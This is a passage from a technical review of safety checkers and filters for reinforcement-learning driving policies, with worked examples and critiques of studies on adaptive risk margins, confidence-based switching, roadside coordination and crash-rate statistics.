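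Hu and colleagues make the claim but add no evidence about checkers, because none of their baselines is a policy with an external checker. They compare their method with a rule-based driver, plain SAC, SAC with a safety constraint, two RL methods that learn a model of traffic, and ten human drivers in a simulator. On a long mixed route, their method succeeded in 95% of drives and plain SAC in 72%, so here too a safety mechanism was associated with better performance.

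Their own system contains a component similar to a checker. During testing, a learned traffic model estimates the risk of each action, and if the risk is too high, the system changes the action by adding random noise. The researchers tested several other components by removing them one at a time, but they did not remove this one, so its effect on performance is unknown.

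## Checks that adapt to risk and confidence

A checker that always assumes the worst case often intervenes when nothing would have gone wrong. Some researchers reduce these interventions by training the policy to avoid situations that trigger the checker. Others let the learned policy drive only when confidence in it is high, or vary the safety margin with the estimated risk.

### Training the policy to avoid interventions

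Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, kept a strict checker and changed the policy. Their simulated car merges or crosses at junctions where obstacles hide part of the traffic. Every 0.3 seconds, the policy chooses a jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of −1.5, 0 or 1.5 m/s³. The checker simulates the next 0.3 seconds under three assumptions:

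- A hidden car is approaching at maximum speed from the nearest point that the ego vehicle cannot see.
- The measured position and speed of each visible car are wrong by three standard deviations, and cars on crossing lanes accelerate as hard as they can.
- The car ahead brakes to a standstill.

The checker accepts the action if, after taking it, the ego vehicle could still stop at least half a metre before the crossing point or clear the junction with at least half a second to spare. Otherwise the checker replaces the action with an emergency manoeuvre with a jerk of up to 5 m/s³. In training, the policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 1 for proposing an unsafe action, which also ends the drive.

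A penalty like this can make a policy too cautious. To make the caution adjustable, Kamran and colleagues used distributional RL, which estimates the whole range of possible rewards for each action instead of only the average. The policy then compares actions by the average of their worst outcomes, and a number α sets what share of outcomes counts as the worst. Suppose "accelerate" earns 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and −1 in the tenth, while "hold" always earns 0.6. With α = 1, all outcomes count, so "accelerate" averages 0.71 and the car accelerates. With α = 0.2, only the worst fifth counts, so "accelerate" averages −0.05 and the car holds. The designer can change α without retraining the policy.

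The researchers compared this policy with a rule-based driver that always takes the fastest safe action, and with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates only average rewards. All three had the checker, and none collided. The table shows the average crossing time and the amount of interference, measured as the sum of squared emergency jerks per drive:

| Driver | Accurate sensors | Noisy sensors |
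|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 7.7 s, 83.6 | 7.8 s, 92.3 |
| DQN | 20.0 s, 10.8 | 21.4 s, 14.2 |
| Adjustable policy, fastest α | 9.8 s, 25.0 | 8.8 s, 43.1 |
| Adjustable policy, most comfortable α | 11.7 s, 10.0 | 11.1 s, 25.5 |

The DQN results confirm the worry about penalties, since DQN avoided most interventions by taking more than twice as long to cross as the rule-based driver. With accurate sensors, the adjustable policy had about as little interference as DQN and crossed 8 seconds faster. Across the three test conditions, the policy's most comfortable setting had 72% to 88% less interference than the rule-based driver but took 43% to 57% longer to cross, an increase the abstract describes as slight.

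The adjustable policy's speed advantage over DQN may come from having learned the task better. It probably does not come from sensitivity to risk, because a policy that optimises only for its worst outcomes should be more cautious than one that maximises the average. The researchers also chose the best of ten values of α using the test scenarios, which slightly inflates the result.

### Letting the learned driver act only when confidence is high

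Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, pair a learned policy with a rule-based driver, which is in charge by default. The learned policy takes over only if two conditions hold:

1. The rule-based driver seems to have difficulty with the situation.
2. Confidence in the learned policy is high.

The aim is to get some benefit from a policy that has not finished training. In a follow-up, *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) let the policy keep learning from data collected while driving. They base the switch on a worst-case confidence value, so a good average from a few drives is not enough to trigger it.

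As a simplified example, suppose the rule-based driver earns 0.80 in some situation, and the learned policy has averaged 0.90 over four drives with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.1, so a cautious estimate two standard errors below the average is 0.70, and the rule-based driver stays in control. After 64 drives with the same average and standard deviation, the cautious estimate is 0.85 and the learned policy takes over.

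Cao, Jiang and colleagues claim that more training always maintains or improves performance, and that the system matches or outperforms the default driver at every stage. They tested it in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, and demonstrated it on the vehicle at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. The demonstration shows that the switching works on a real car, but provides little evidence about rare failures. The guarantee is also relative to the default driver, so a system that meets it can still have every collision that the default driver would have had.

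*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) separately estimates two causes of low confidence. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the traffic, such as whether a car will emerge from behind a building. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training, for instance when the policy first encounters a speeding driver. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

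To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, the method learns the distribution of rewards, as Kamran and colleagues do, and calculates its variance. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, it trains several networks on different samples of the experience. Each network's output includes a random part that training cannot change. The trainable part learns to compensate for it in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones the random parts make the networks disagree.

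Suppose five networks estimate the reward for crossing now:

| Situation | Estimates | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8.1, 7.9, 8.0, 8.2, 7.8 | 8.0 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar | 9, 2, 7, 12, 10 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

An ordinary policy would treat the two situations alike. With a variance threshold of 1, the car crosses in the familiar situation and switches to a backup policy in the unfamiliar one. The complete system has separate thresholds for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and uses the backup policy if either variance exceeds its threshold. At simulated junctions with blocked views, Hoel and colleagues used the aleatoric estimate to trade risk against crossing time and the epistemic estimate to identify situations missing from the training.

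Variance measures the policy's uncertainty about the outcome, not how bad the outcome will be. If every available action is certain to end in a crash, the variance is low and the backup policy stays off. The backup policy also has to work in exactly the situations that are unfamiliar to the learned policy. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) also aims to detect unreliable decisions and protect the car from them.

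### Safety limits that follow estimated risk

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, adjust the checker itself. Their method has four steps:

1. They train a driving agent in the CARLA simulator that chooses how far ahead to plan, between 0.5 and 4 seconds. They expect it to plan further ahead in easy traffic than in dangerous traffic, as people do.
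2. A second network learns to predict the agent's planning time from the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. The method converts this time into a risk between 0 and 100%, where a short planning time means high risk. (The printed formula does the reverse, probably by mistake.)
3. From the risk, the checker sets an adjustment time T_c, from 4 seconds at no risk to 0.5 seconds at maximum risk.
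4. It calculates the acceleration that would bring the ego vehicle to a safe distance from each neighbour within T_c, and intervenes if the policy's action exceeds this limit.

For a car ahead, the limit is

a_safe = 2 (d − S_safe + T_c · Δv) / T_c²,

where d is the distance, Δv the other car's speed minus the ego vehicle's, and S_safe the safe distance in metres, equal to the ego vehicle's speed in km/h. At 12 m/s (43.2 km/h), S_safe is 43.2 metres. If the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, the limits are:

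| Estimated risk | T_c | Limit at 40 m | Limit at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 s | −1.4 m/s² | −0.15 m/s² |
| 57% | 2 s | −3.6 m/s² | +1.4 m/s² |
| 86% | 1 s | −10.4 m/s² | +9.6 m/s² |

The method does not always become more cautious in dangerous traffic. At 40 metres, the limit tightens as the risk rises, as Yang and colleagues intend. But at 50 metres, where the car is still outside the safe distance, a higher risk loosens the limit. With a short T_c, the formula leaves out what happens more than a second later, so the car may accelerate towards the one ahead.

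The researchers compared the adaptive limit with fixed values of T_c in dense three-lane traffic:

| Limit | Interventions in training | Interventions after training | Speed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.7% | 2.2% | 12.66 m/s |
| Fixed, 1 s | 5.6% | 3.3% | 11.97 m/s |
| Fixed, 3 s | 5.3% | 3.0% | 11.94 m/s |
| Fixed, 5 s | 5.4% | 2.9% | 12.31 m/s |
| Fixed, 7 s | 6.2% | 2.3% | 12.47 m/s |

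After training, no version with a safety limit had a collision, while plain SAC drove at 13.10 m/s and collided in 27.5% of drives. Yang and colleagues' claim that their method halves the intervention rate holds during training. Afterwards, the adaptive limit's intervention rate is only 0.1 percentage points below that of the best fixed limit, and the car is 1.5% faster. Adaptation seems to have helped the policy's training more than its final performance.

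They also ran the system on a real car at a closed Tongji University test site with 430 metres of road. The car drove on the real road and in a simulation at the same time, changing lanes and overtaking in response to simulated traffic. This tested the method with real vehicle motion, but not with the sensor errors that real neighbouring cars would cause.

### Spending a safety budget

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives each drive a budget for risk. Every action has a cost that rises as the car gets closer to others, and the checker permits an action only if its cost is at most

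τ = g · (remaining budget) / (remaining decisions).

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changes quickly. If the action's cost value is too high, the checker replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted proximity risk.

With a budget of 10 for 100 decisions and g = 1, the limit starts at 0.1 per decision. If the car has used 8 by the halfway point, the limit falls to 0.04. If it has used nothing, the limit rises to 0.2 and keeps rising while the car continues to use nothing, so the last action may use the entire budget. The rule therefore controls the total cost of a drive, but it lets a car that has driven carefully take a large risk near the end.

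Tomashevskiy tested the same DQN policy with and without the checker on four tasks in the highway-env simulator: merging, motorway driving, crossing a junction and following a racetrack. Each task had four levels of change in the traffic. The checker reduced the average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. In merging with the strongest changes, the rate fell only from 2.54% to 1.98%.

The merging figures look unreliable. Without the checker, the collision rates at the three levels with changing traffic are 0.1231, 0.1992 and 0.0254. The minimum distances in the same tests are 12.31, 19.92 and 25.41, with identical standard deviations. This suggests that numbers from one table ended up in another, so the average improvement may be wrong too.

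Even with correct figures, the experiment could not show that adapting the limit helps, because it includes no checker with a fixed limit. It also doesn't report speed, reward or how often the checker intervened. Tomashevskiy proves a bound on the lost reward. If the checker intervenes in at most 5% of decisions, each intervention lowers the immediate reward by at most 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the total loss is at most 0.05 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 0.5. But the proof assumes that drives with and without the checker differ only at the moments of intervention, while in traffic one missed gap can change the rest of the drive.

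### Predicted risk and a variable margin

The 2025 method of Hu and colleagues uses estimated risk throughout training. A group of neural networks predicts the next traffic state and its cost, which is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation. The networks predict in rounds to represent drivers who respond to one another. The first round uses only the current state and the ego vehicle's action, and each later round also uses the previous round's prediction.

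The risk of an action combines the predicted cost c with the uncertainty σ, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

risk = 0.9 c + 0.1 σ.

The uncertainty includes both kinds that Hoel and colleagues distinguish, and it increases when nearby cars travel at very different speeds. A predicted cost of 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.32. When the uncertainty is high, the system also predicts fewer steps ahead, because errors grow with every step. This avoids acting on bad long-range predictions, but it leaves the car with less information about what lies ahead when the traffic is hardest to understand.

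The safety margin depends on the same uncertainty. The system subtracts

b · σ · |z| · u

from the predicted distance to each neighbouring car, where b is a number between 0 and 1 from another network, z a random draw from a standard normal distribution and u a scaling factor. Suppose b is 0.8 and u is 10 metres. The average of |z| is about 0.8, so the average margin is 3.2 metres when σ is 0.5 and 0.6 metres when σ is 0.1. Because of the random draw, about 8% of margins are less than an eighth of the average, even in traffic that the model finds very uncertain.

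The policy learns through constrained RL, with a limit of 0.5 on expected risk. Unsafe outcomes also receive a low fixed value, calculated so that no later reward can make them worthwhile.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on a long simulated route with junctions, a roundabout, traffic lights and a motorway:

| Method | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.05 |
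| FNI-RL, which also learns a traffic model | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| SAC without a constraint | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Rule-based driver | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The accompanying text gives a collision rate below 0.01, but the table gives 0.05. The table is more believable, since 5% of drives failed and none of them involved a red-light violation. A rate of one collision in 20 drives is much lower than plain SAC's, but still far too high for a real road.

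It is also unclear how much the variable margin contributed. When the researchers removed it, the collision rate late in training rose by 3.5% (presumably percentage points) from 6%. Removing the prediction rounds raised it by 5%. They did not test a fixed margin, so the experiment shows that some margin helps, but not that it has to vary. They acknowledge that they tested the method only in simulation and that future work needs more realistic sensor noise.

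### When the estimate is wrong

A margin that shrinks when the risk seems low offers the least protection when the system fails to detect a danger. Suppose a wide margin prevents a collision in 99% of dangerous moments and a narrow one in 80%. An adaptive checker that detects the danger nine times out of ten, and uses the wide margin only then, prevents 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80%, or 97.1%, of collisions. It fails to prevent 2.9%, nearly three times the 1% for a checker that always uses the wide margin. The real effect could be worse, because a narrow margin may work especially badly for dangers that are hard to detect.

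Measuring uncertainty helps only if the system detects it and responds strongly enough. The networks of Hoel and colleagues may agree and still be wrong, for example if they were trained in a simulator where nobody runs a red light. In the formula of Hu and colleagues, uncertainty adds at most 0.1 to the risk. If the model predicts no collision with maximum uncertainty, the risk is therefore 0.1, far below the training limit of 0.5.

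Yang and colleagues are only partly right that errors in the risk estimate hardly matter. As they argue, the checker calculates its limit from the actual positions and speeds of the cars, but the limit also depends on T_c, which comes from the risk estimate. In the example with a gap of 40 metres, a correct risk estimate of 86% would require the car to brake as hard as it can. If the network wrongly estimates the risk as zero, the checker requires braking of only 1.4 m/s².

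In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) train two risk networks and use the higher estimate to guard against underestimating risk. They accept that this will sometimes exaggerate the risk. Using the higher estimate gives no protection when both networks miss the same danger. Their system also corrects a risky action in small steps and stops after a set number, even if the action is still above the risk limit.

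Kamran and colleagues avoid the problem because their checker does not depend on the learned estimate. If the policy's estimate of another driver is wrong, the checker still assumes the worst case and the car brakes sharply. An adaptive checker can get similar protection by treating a verified safe distance as the minimum and using the risk estimate only to add to it. If the estimate misses a danger, the car loses the extra margin but keeps the minimum distance. However, such a checker still rejects every safe action that the minimum distance rules out, so it cannot remove the conservatism of worst-case assumptions.

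## Tests on vehicles and in recent traffic simulations

Nearly all the results so far come from simulators. The exceptions include tests by Kochdumper and colleagues on a half-metre model car, by Yang and colleagues on a car at a closed site with simulated surrounding vehicles, and by Cao and colleagues on an experimental vehicle. In a 2022 test in Las Vegas, a checker ran on a busy public road.

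### A trajectory filter on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a planner that the self-driving company Motional ran on its own car. In inverse RL, the algorithm infers the reward from recordings of human driving, so nobody has to write it by hand. The planner works in three steps:

1. It generates 50 to 150 trajectories along the route, with accelerations from −5 to +1.5 m/s².
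2. A hand-written filter removes the unsafe ones.
3. A neural network scores the rest, and the car follows the best.

The filter is therefore a form of masking. It assumes that the car follows the candidate trajectory for one second and then brakes, building up gradually to 2.5 m/s². Meanwhile, every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². A candidate passes if the distance to the road user ahead never falls below 1.5 metres.

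If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the candidate holds that speed, the ego vehicle needs 33.5 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 14.3, and the candidate passes only if the gap is at least 20.7 metres. In an emergency, the car ahead can brake much harder than the assumed 3.5 m/s², but the filter also assumes weak braking by the ego vehicle, which leaves a margin. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle has 27 metres to stop. It needs 20 metres with a delay of one second and braking at 5 m/s².

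The filter offers less protection against cars beside the ego vehicle because it checks only the distance to the road user ahead. Motional's researchers also limited the driving task by removing recordings with lane changes from the training data, since they mainly wanted the planner to learn to follow traffic.

On the Strip, a trained operator sat in the car and took over in construction zones, at bus stops and for emergency vehicles. The traffic was heavy, with abrupt braking, aggressive cut-ins and busy hotel drop-off zones. The public-road results were:

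| | Driven autonomously | Takeovers for undesired behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 14.2 of 17.7 km | 2 |
| With the filter | 11.1 of 13.7 km | 0 |

If the filter had no effect, there would still be about a 31% chance that both incidents happened during the unfiltered driving. The test therefore shows that a car with this filter can make progress in dense traffic, but not that the filter made it safer.

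The better evidence on safety comes from simulation. The researchers tested the filter in 3,000 ten-second scenes, in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The filter lowered the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1%, or from about nine collisions to three if the rate counts scenes. The tailgating rate fell from 1.7% to 0.6%. The progress score, on which the human driver gets 1, fell from 0.986 to 0.971.

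Removing unsafe trajectories had a larger effect during training. For each scene, the algorithm picks the candidate closest to what the human did and uses it as the example to imitate. When the researchers left in possibly unsafe candidates, the trained planner's collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%.

### Barrier functions for several connected cars

Other recent work considers many automated cars at once, so far only in simulation. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) tests filters on maps of a roundabout and a junction in Aachen, with 16 and 12 cars. All the cars use the same RL policy, which outputs a speed and a steering angle every tenth of a second. They also broadcast their positions, speeds and routes to one another.

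The study's main question is how far ahead a control barrier function has to look. A one-step version limits how fast the distance to an obstacle may shrink, for example by at most 20% per step. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres per step, so this rule does not make it brake until the distance is below 7 metres, but the car needs 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s². The optimisation problem then has no solution, and the guarantee is lost.

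Xu and colleagues instead predict what would happen if all the cars braked as hard as possible along their routes until they stood still. The smallest clearance during this manoeuvre is the backup value B, and the filter requires

B(next step) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(now),

where λ is between 0 and 1. For the car in the example, 20 metres from a stationary obstacle, B is about 4 metres, and the filter starts to restrict the car while it can still stop. If B is not negative now, joint braking is always a permitted action, so the filter can never run out of options. Each car computes its own correction. The two cars in a pair share the permitted loss of clearance between them, and the one that is approaching the other gets the larger share.

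To challenge the filters, the researchers used ten policies from an early stage of training, which still collided often. They tested each policy on the map where it had trained and on the other map, in 60 one-minute simulations per filter. In the table, "New filter" means the one based on B. Collisions include contact with the lane boundary. A fallback occurs when a car switches to full braking because the filter found no acceptable correction.

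| Filter | Collisions per km | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions | Cars reaching their goal per second | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | – | 0.87 | – |
| One step, simplified lanes | 1.22 | – | 0.75 | 4.7 ms |
| One step, exact shapes | 0.61 | – | 0.91 | 8.0 ms |
| One step, cars as discs | 0.47 | – | 1.04 | 7.1 ms |
| One step, smoothed distances | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | 11.3 ms |
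| One step, distances by optimisation | 0.25 | – | 1.12 | 15.8 ms |
| Backup CBF, fixed horizon | 0 | 3.3 | 1.19 | 15.5 ms |
| New filter, clearance split in half | 0 | 4.7 | 1.21 | 14.2 ms |
| Model Predictive Shielding | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 | 12.3 ms |
| New filter, one calculation for all cars | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 | 80.6 ms |
| New filter, cars as capsules | 0 | 6.9 | 1.20 | 9.0 ms |
| New filter | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 12.6 ms |

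Only the filters that simulate a backup manoeuvre avoided all collisions, on both familiar and unfamiliar maps. Modelling the cars' shapes more exactly did not make up for a short horizon. Two of the collision-free filters relied partly on luck, because the backup CBF with a fixed horizon lost its guarantee in 14 of the 60 runs and the version with the half split lost it in 4.

Model Predictive Shielding, which can only accept an action or brake fully, used its fallback 20 times as often as the new filter did. Its throughput was less than 2% lower, so the extra braking slowed traffic very little. The braking may have affected comfort more, but this test did not measure comfort.

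The rise in throughput from 0.87 to about 1.2 is partly due to the weak policies, because cars that collide do not reach their goals. But fully trained policies with an ordinary safety reward and no filter reached only 1.08 on their own map and 0.92 on the other.

The researchers then continued training with the new filter on and a penalty for each correction. None of the 20 training runs had a collision. With the filter off afterwards, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre, down from 0.89. They had not come to depend on the checker, unlike the policies in the Munich group's lane-change study, which were trained without such a penalty. When the filter was on, it changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7% before.

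### Faster than human drivers at a roundabout

In another simulation, Xu and colleagues replaced all 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recordings of the same roundabout with filtered policies. The vehicles drove 115 km in total without a collision. Median travel time fell 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, and the share of vehicles that stopped before entering fell from 13.8% to 2.0%.

Most of the saving comes from entering smaller gaps. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering when the next car in the roundabout was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies had the same chance at 1.4 seconds. The filter does not encode right of way, so it permits any entry for which the other car can brake in time. In one scene, a car already in the roundabout slowed from 8.8 to about 3 m/s to let another car enter, whereas the human driver in the entering car's position had waited more than five seconds.

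This works because every car has the others' routes and brakes when necessary. The calculation assumes that communication is reliable and instant, and that both cars can start braking immediately. A human driver in the roundabout who took one second to react would travel another 8.8 metres at that speed, which the prediction leaves out. The researchers also excluded all periods with pedestrians or cyclists. The ride was rougher than with human drivers, with about four times the jerk.

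The simulator moves the cars with the same kinematic bicycle model that the filter uses for its predictions, so the absence of collisions confirms the proof and the program but does not show that the model matches real cars. The researchers plan to test the method in their laboratory.

Computing time should not prevent this. With 50 cars in the roundabout, the filter took 8 milliseconds per step on average, within the 100-millisecond interval. A single calculation for all the cars together took longer than the interval when there were 20 or more cars.

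### A roadside unit that oversees several cars

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, move the checker out of the car. Their system, CoSafe, runs on a roadside unit that receives the planned trajectories and processed sensor data of the automated cars nearby. It predicts the next three seconds and looks for four hazards:

- collisions;
- failure to stop at a red light or stop sign;
- deadlock, where cars wait for one another in a circle;
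- stalling, where a car stands still for no good reason.

Cars that face no hazard keep their own plans. For the others, CoSafe generates several alternative trajectories, removes those that would hit other traffic or leave the road, and searches for the best combination in which no two conflict, using braking only as a last resort. It also records which car has to yield, so that the order of priority does not change at every step.

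The test took place in the CARLA simulator, on 46 routes with two to eight automated cars as well as other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and falls with each violation. On each route, the researchers average the completed share over all the automated cars but multiply their infraction scores, so one car's violations lower the score for the whole group. If two cars complete 100% and 80% of their routes, and one has an infraction score of 0.6 while the other has no violations, the driving score is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

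The baseline is the same driving system without CoSafe. The seven systems are a conventional modular one (Autoware), three neural networks that plan directly from sensor data (TCP, UniAD and VAD), and three that use a language model, shared sensor data or negotiation between cars.

| Driving system | Score without CoSafe | Score with CoSafe | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
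| TCP | 71.4 | 92.4 | 34 | 3 |
| UniAD | 35.2 | 79.3 | 159 | 15 |
| VAD | 30.9 | 81.6 | 144 | 11 |
| LMDrive | 64.5 | 88.3 | 52 | 14 |
| CoDriving | 68.0 | 91.8 | 48 | 5 |
| CoLMDriver | 79.8 | 91.2 | 27 | 7 |
| Autoware | 42.6 | 78.6 | 28 | 5 |

The abstract gives an average improvement in driving score of 70.03%. This is the mean of seven relative gains, which range from 14% for CoLMDriver to 165% for VAD, so the weakest drivers contribute most to it. The average score rises by 54%, from 56 to 86. The 87.80% reduction in violations is the drop in the total from 492 to 60. UniAD and VAD account for 303 of the 492, but without them the reduction is still 82%.

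Little of Autoware's gain came from avoiding crashes, since it had only two collisions without CoSafe. Without CoSafe, it completed 45% of its routes on average, mostly because cars blocked one another. CoSafe raised that share to 82%. A checker can thus recover progress if its rules also cover cars that wait unnecessarily. With VAD and CoDriving, the completed share fell slightly, from 97% to 91% and from 95% to 93% respectively.

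The replacement trajectories also had to be coordinated. ARGUS, which checks each car separately, reduced collisions but increased deadlocks with all three systems tested. With VAD, deadlocks rose from 1 to 16. When the researchers had CoSafe choose the best replacement for each car independently, TCP's collisions rose to 82, from 21 with no checker. A replacement that is safe beside another car's original plan may be unsafe once that car also changes its plan.

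CoSafe tolerated imperfect communication fairly well. When messages arrived half a second late, TCP's score fell from 92 to 83 and its collisions rose from two to six, which was still much better than without CoSafe. For about one in six interventions, the corresponding run without CoSafe had no violation within the next three seconds, so some of these interventions were probably unnecessary.

### Correcting a driver only where it can recover

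Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, leave a trained driver unchanged and add a learned correction, which a gate switches on and off:

π_r(s) = π(s) + g(s) · δ(s).

Here π is the original policy, δ the correction and g the gate, which is 0 or 1. The feasible set contains the states from which the original policy will stay safe indefinitely. The recoverable set contains those from which it would eventually fail, but a correction can still bring the car back to the feasible set. The gate should open only in the recoverable set.

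This checker looks for a way back to situations that the original policy can handle, so the correction never has to take over the whole drive. Most checkers instead test whether any safe continuation exists. In one simulated scene, the ego vehicle braked under the original policy when a car pulled out from the side, and the two collided. With the correction, the ego vehicle sped up in three short bursts, from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s in total, and passed in front of the other car.

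The proof of safety assumes that both sets are known exactly, but in practice two neural networks estimate them. The gate opens when the estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and the estimated recoverability is at least 0.1, and closes when the estimated feasibility exceeds 0.9. The gap between the two feasibility thresholds creates the same kind of hysteresis as in a state machine.

Guan and Li tested the method in 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, which is based on real driving recordings. The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of them. The correction made 117 of these safe, or 48%, but 13 of the 1,464 scenarios that had been safe became unsafe. The number of unsafe scenarios fell from 244 to 140, a reduction of 43%. Of the 127 scenarios that remained unsafe, the gate never opened in 42, and in the other 85 it opened but the correction was not enough.

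Retraining the whole policy network with RL on the same unsafe scenarios used to train the correction worked much worse. The retrained policy fixed 45.5% of the failures but crashed or left the road in 593 scenarios that the original policy had handled safely. This is a good reason to keep safety corrections separate from the driver.

### Errors that planner and checker share

Guan and Li's gate is only partly separate from the driver. Its feasibility network takes the original model's internal features as input, so if the model fails to detect a cyclist, the gate may miss the cyclist too.

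Shared perception of this kind is common. Motional's filter and scoring network rely on the same list of detected road users. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a final safety filter to a larger simulated driving system, using the same record of objects as the system's driving skills. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that shared representations and data can make several components fail together. In their hypothetical example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and has too little time to stop.

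If a planner's detector and a checker's detector each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about one time in a million. If the planner and checker share a detector, both will miss one pedestrian in 1,000. With two different detectors, the rate of shared misses is usually between these, because darkness and heavy rain affect both.

CoSafe provides some evidence that additional viewpoints help. TCP had 2 collisions when it used sensor data from both the cars and the roadside unit, and 14 when it used only the roadside unit's data. The combined data still pass through a single network, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining failures to imperfect perception.

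The roundabout simulation avoids the problem because every car reports its exact position and speed. Its zero collisions therefore do not show how the checker would perform with undetected road users. A stricter safety rule would not help either, because the checker cannot enforce any distance from a pedestrian who is missing from its input.

### Rare events and too few kilometres

Researchers often test checkers on selected difficult scenes because ordinary driving contains few dangerous moments. The balance of benefits and harms may differ on ordinary roads. In the nuPlan test, the original policy failed in 14% of scenarios. The correction prevented 48% of these failures but caused new ones in 0.9% of the drives that had been safe. At these rates, it would cause more failures than it prevents if the original policy failed in fewer than about 1.8% of scenarios. The correction might also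 spoil fewer safe drives on easy roads, but a test on difficult scenes cannot show whether it does.

Short tests cannot establish a crash rate either. If a car drives n kilometres without a crash, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/n per kilometre (with 95% confidence). The same limitation applies to Liu and colleagues' 30 test drives per traffic density. The 115 km in the roundabout are compatible with one collision every 38 km, even for the simulated traffic. Motional's 11 km with the filter would be compatible with one every 4 km, and an operator was on board to prevent collisions.

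Human drivers in San Francisco have about one crash of any severity per 24,800 km. A self-driving car would have to drive about 74,000 km there without even a minor crash to show that it does at least as well. For a comparison with the US average of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, it would have to drive 2.4 million km.

Measuring the effect of the checker takes longer still, because it requires enough crashes to compare. Suppose a policy without a checker crashes as often as the average US driver, and the checker halves that rate. A developer would need about 40 million km of driving with the checker and another 40 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.
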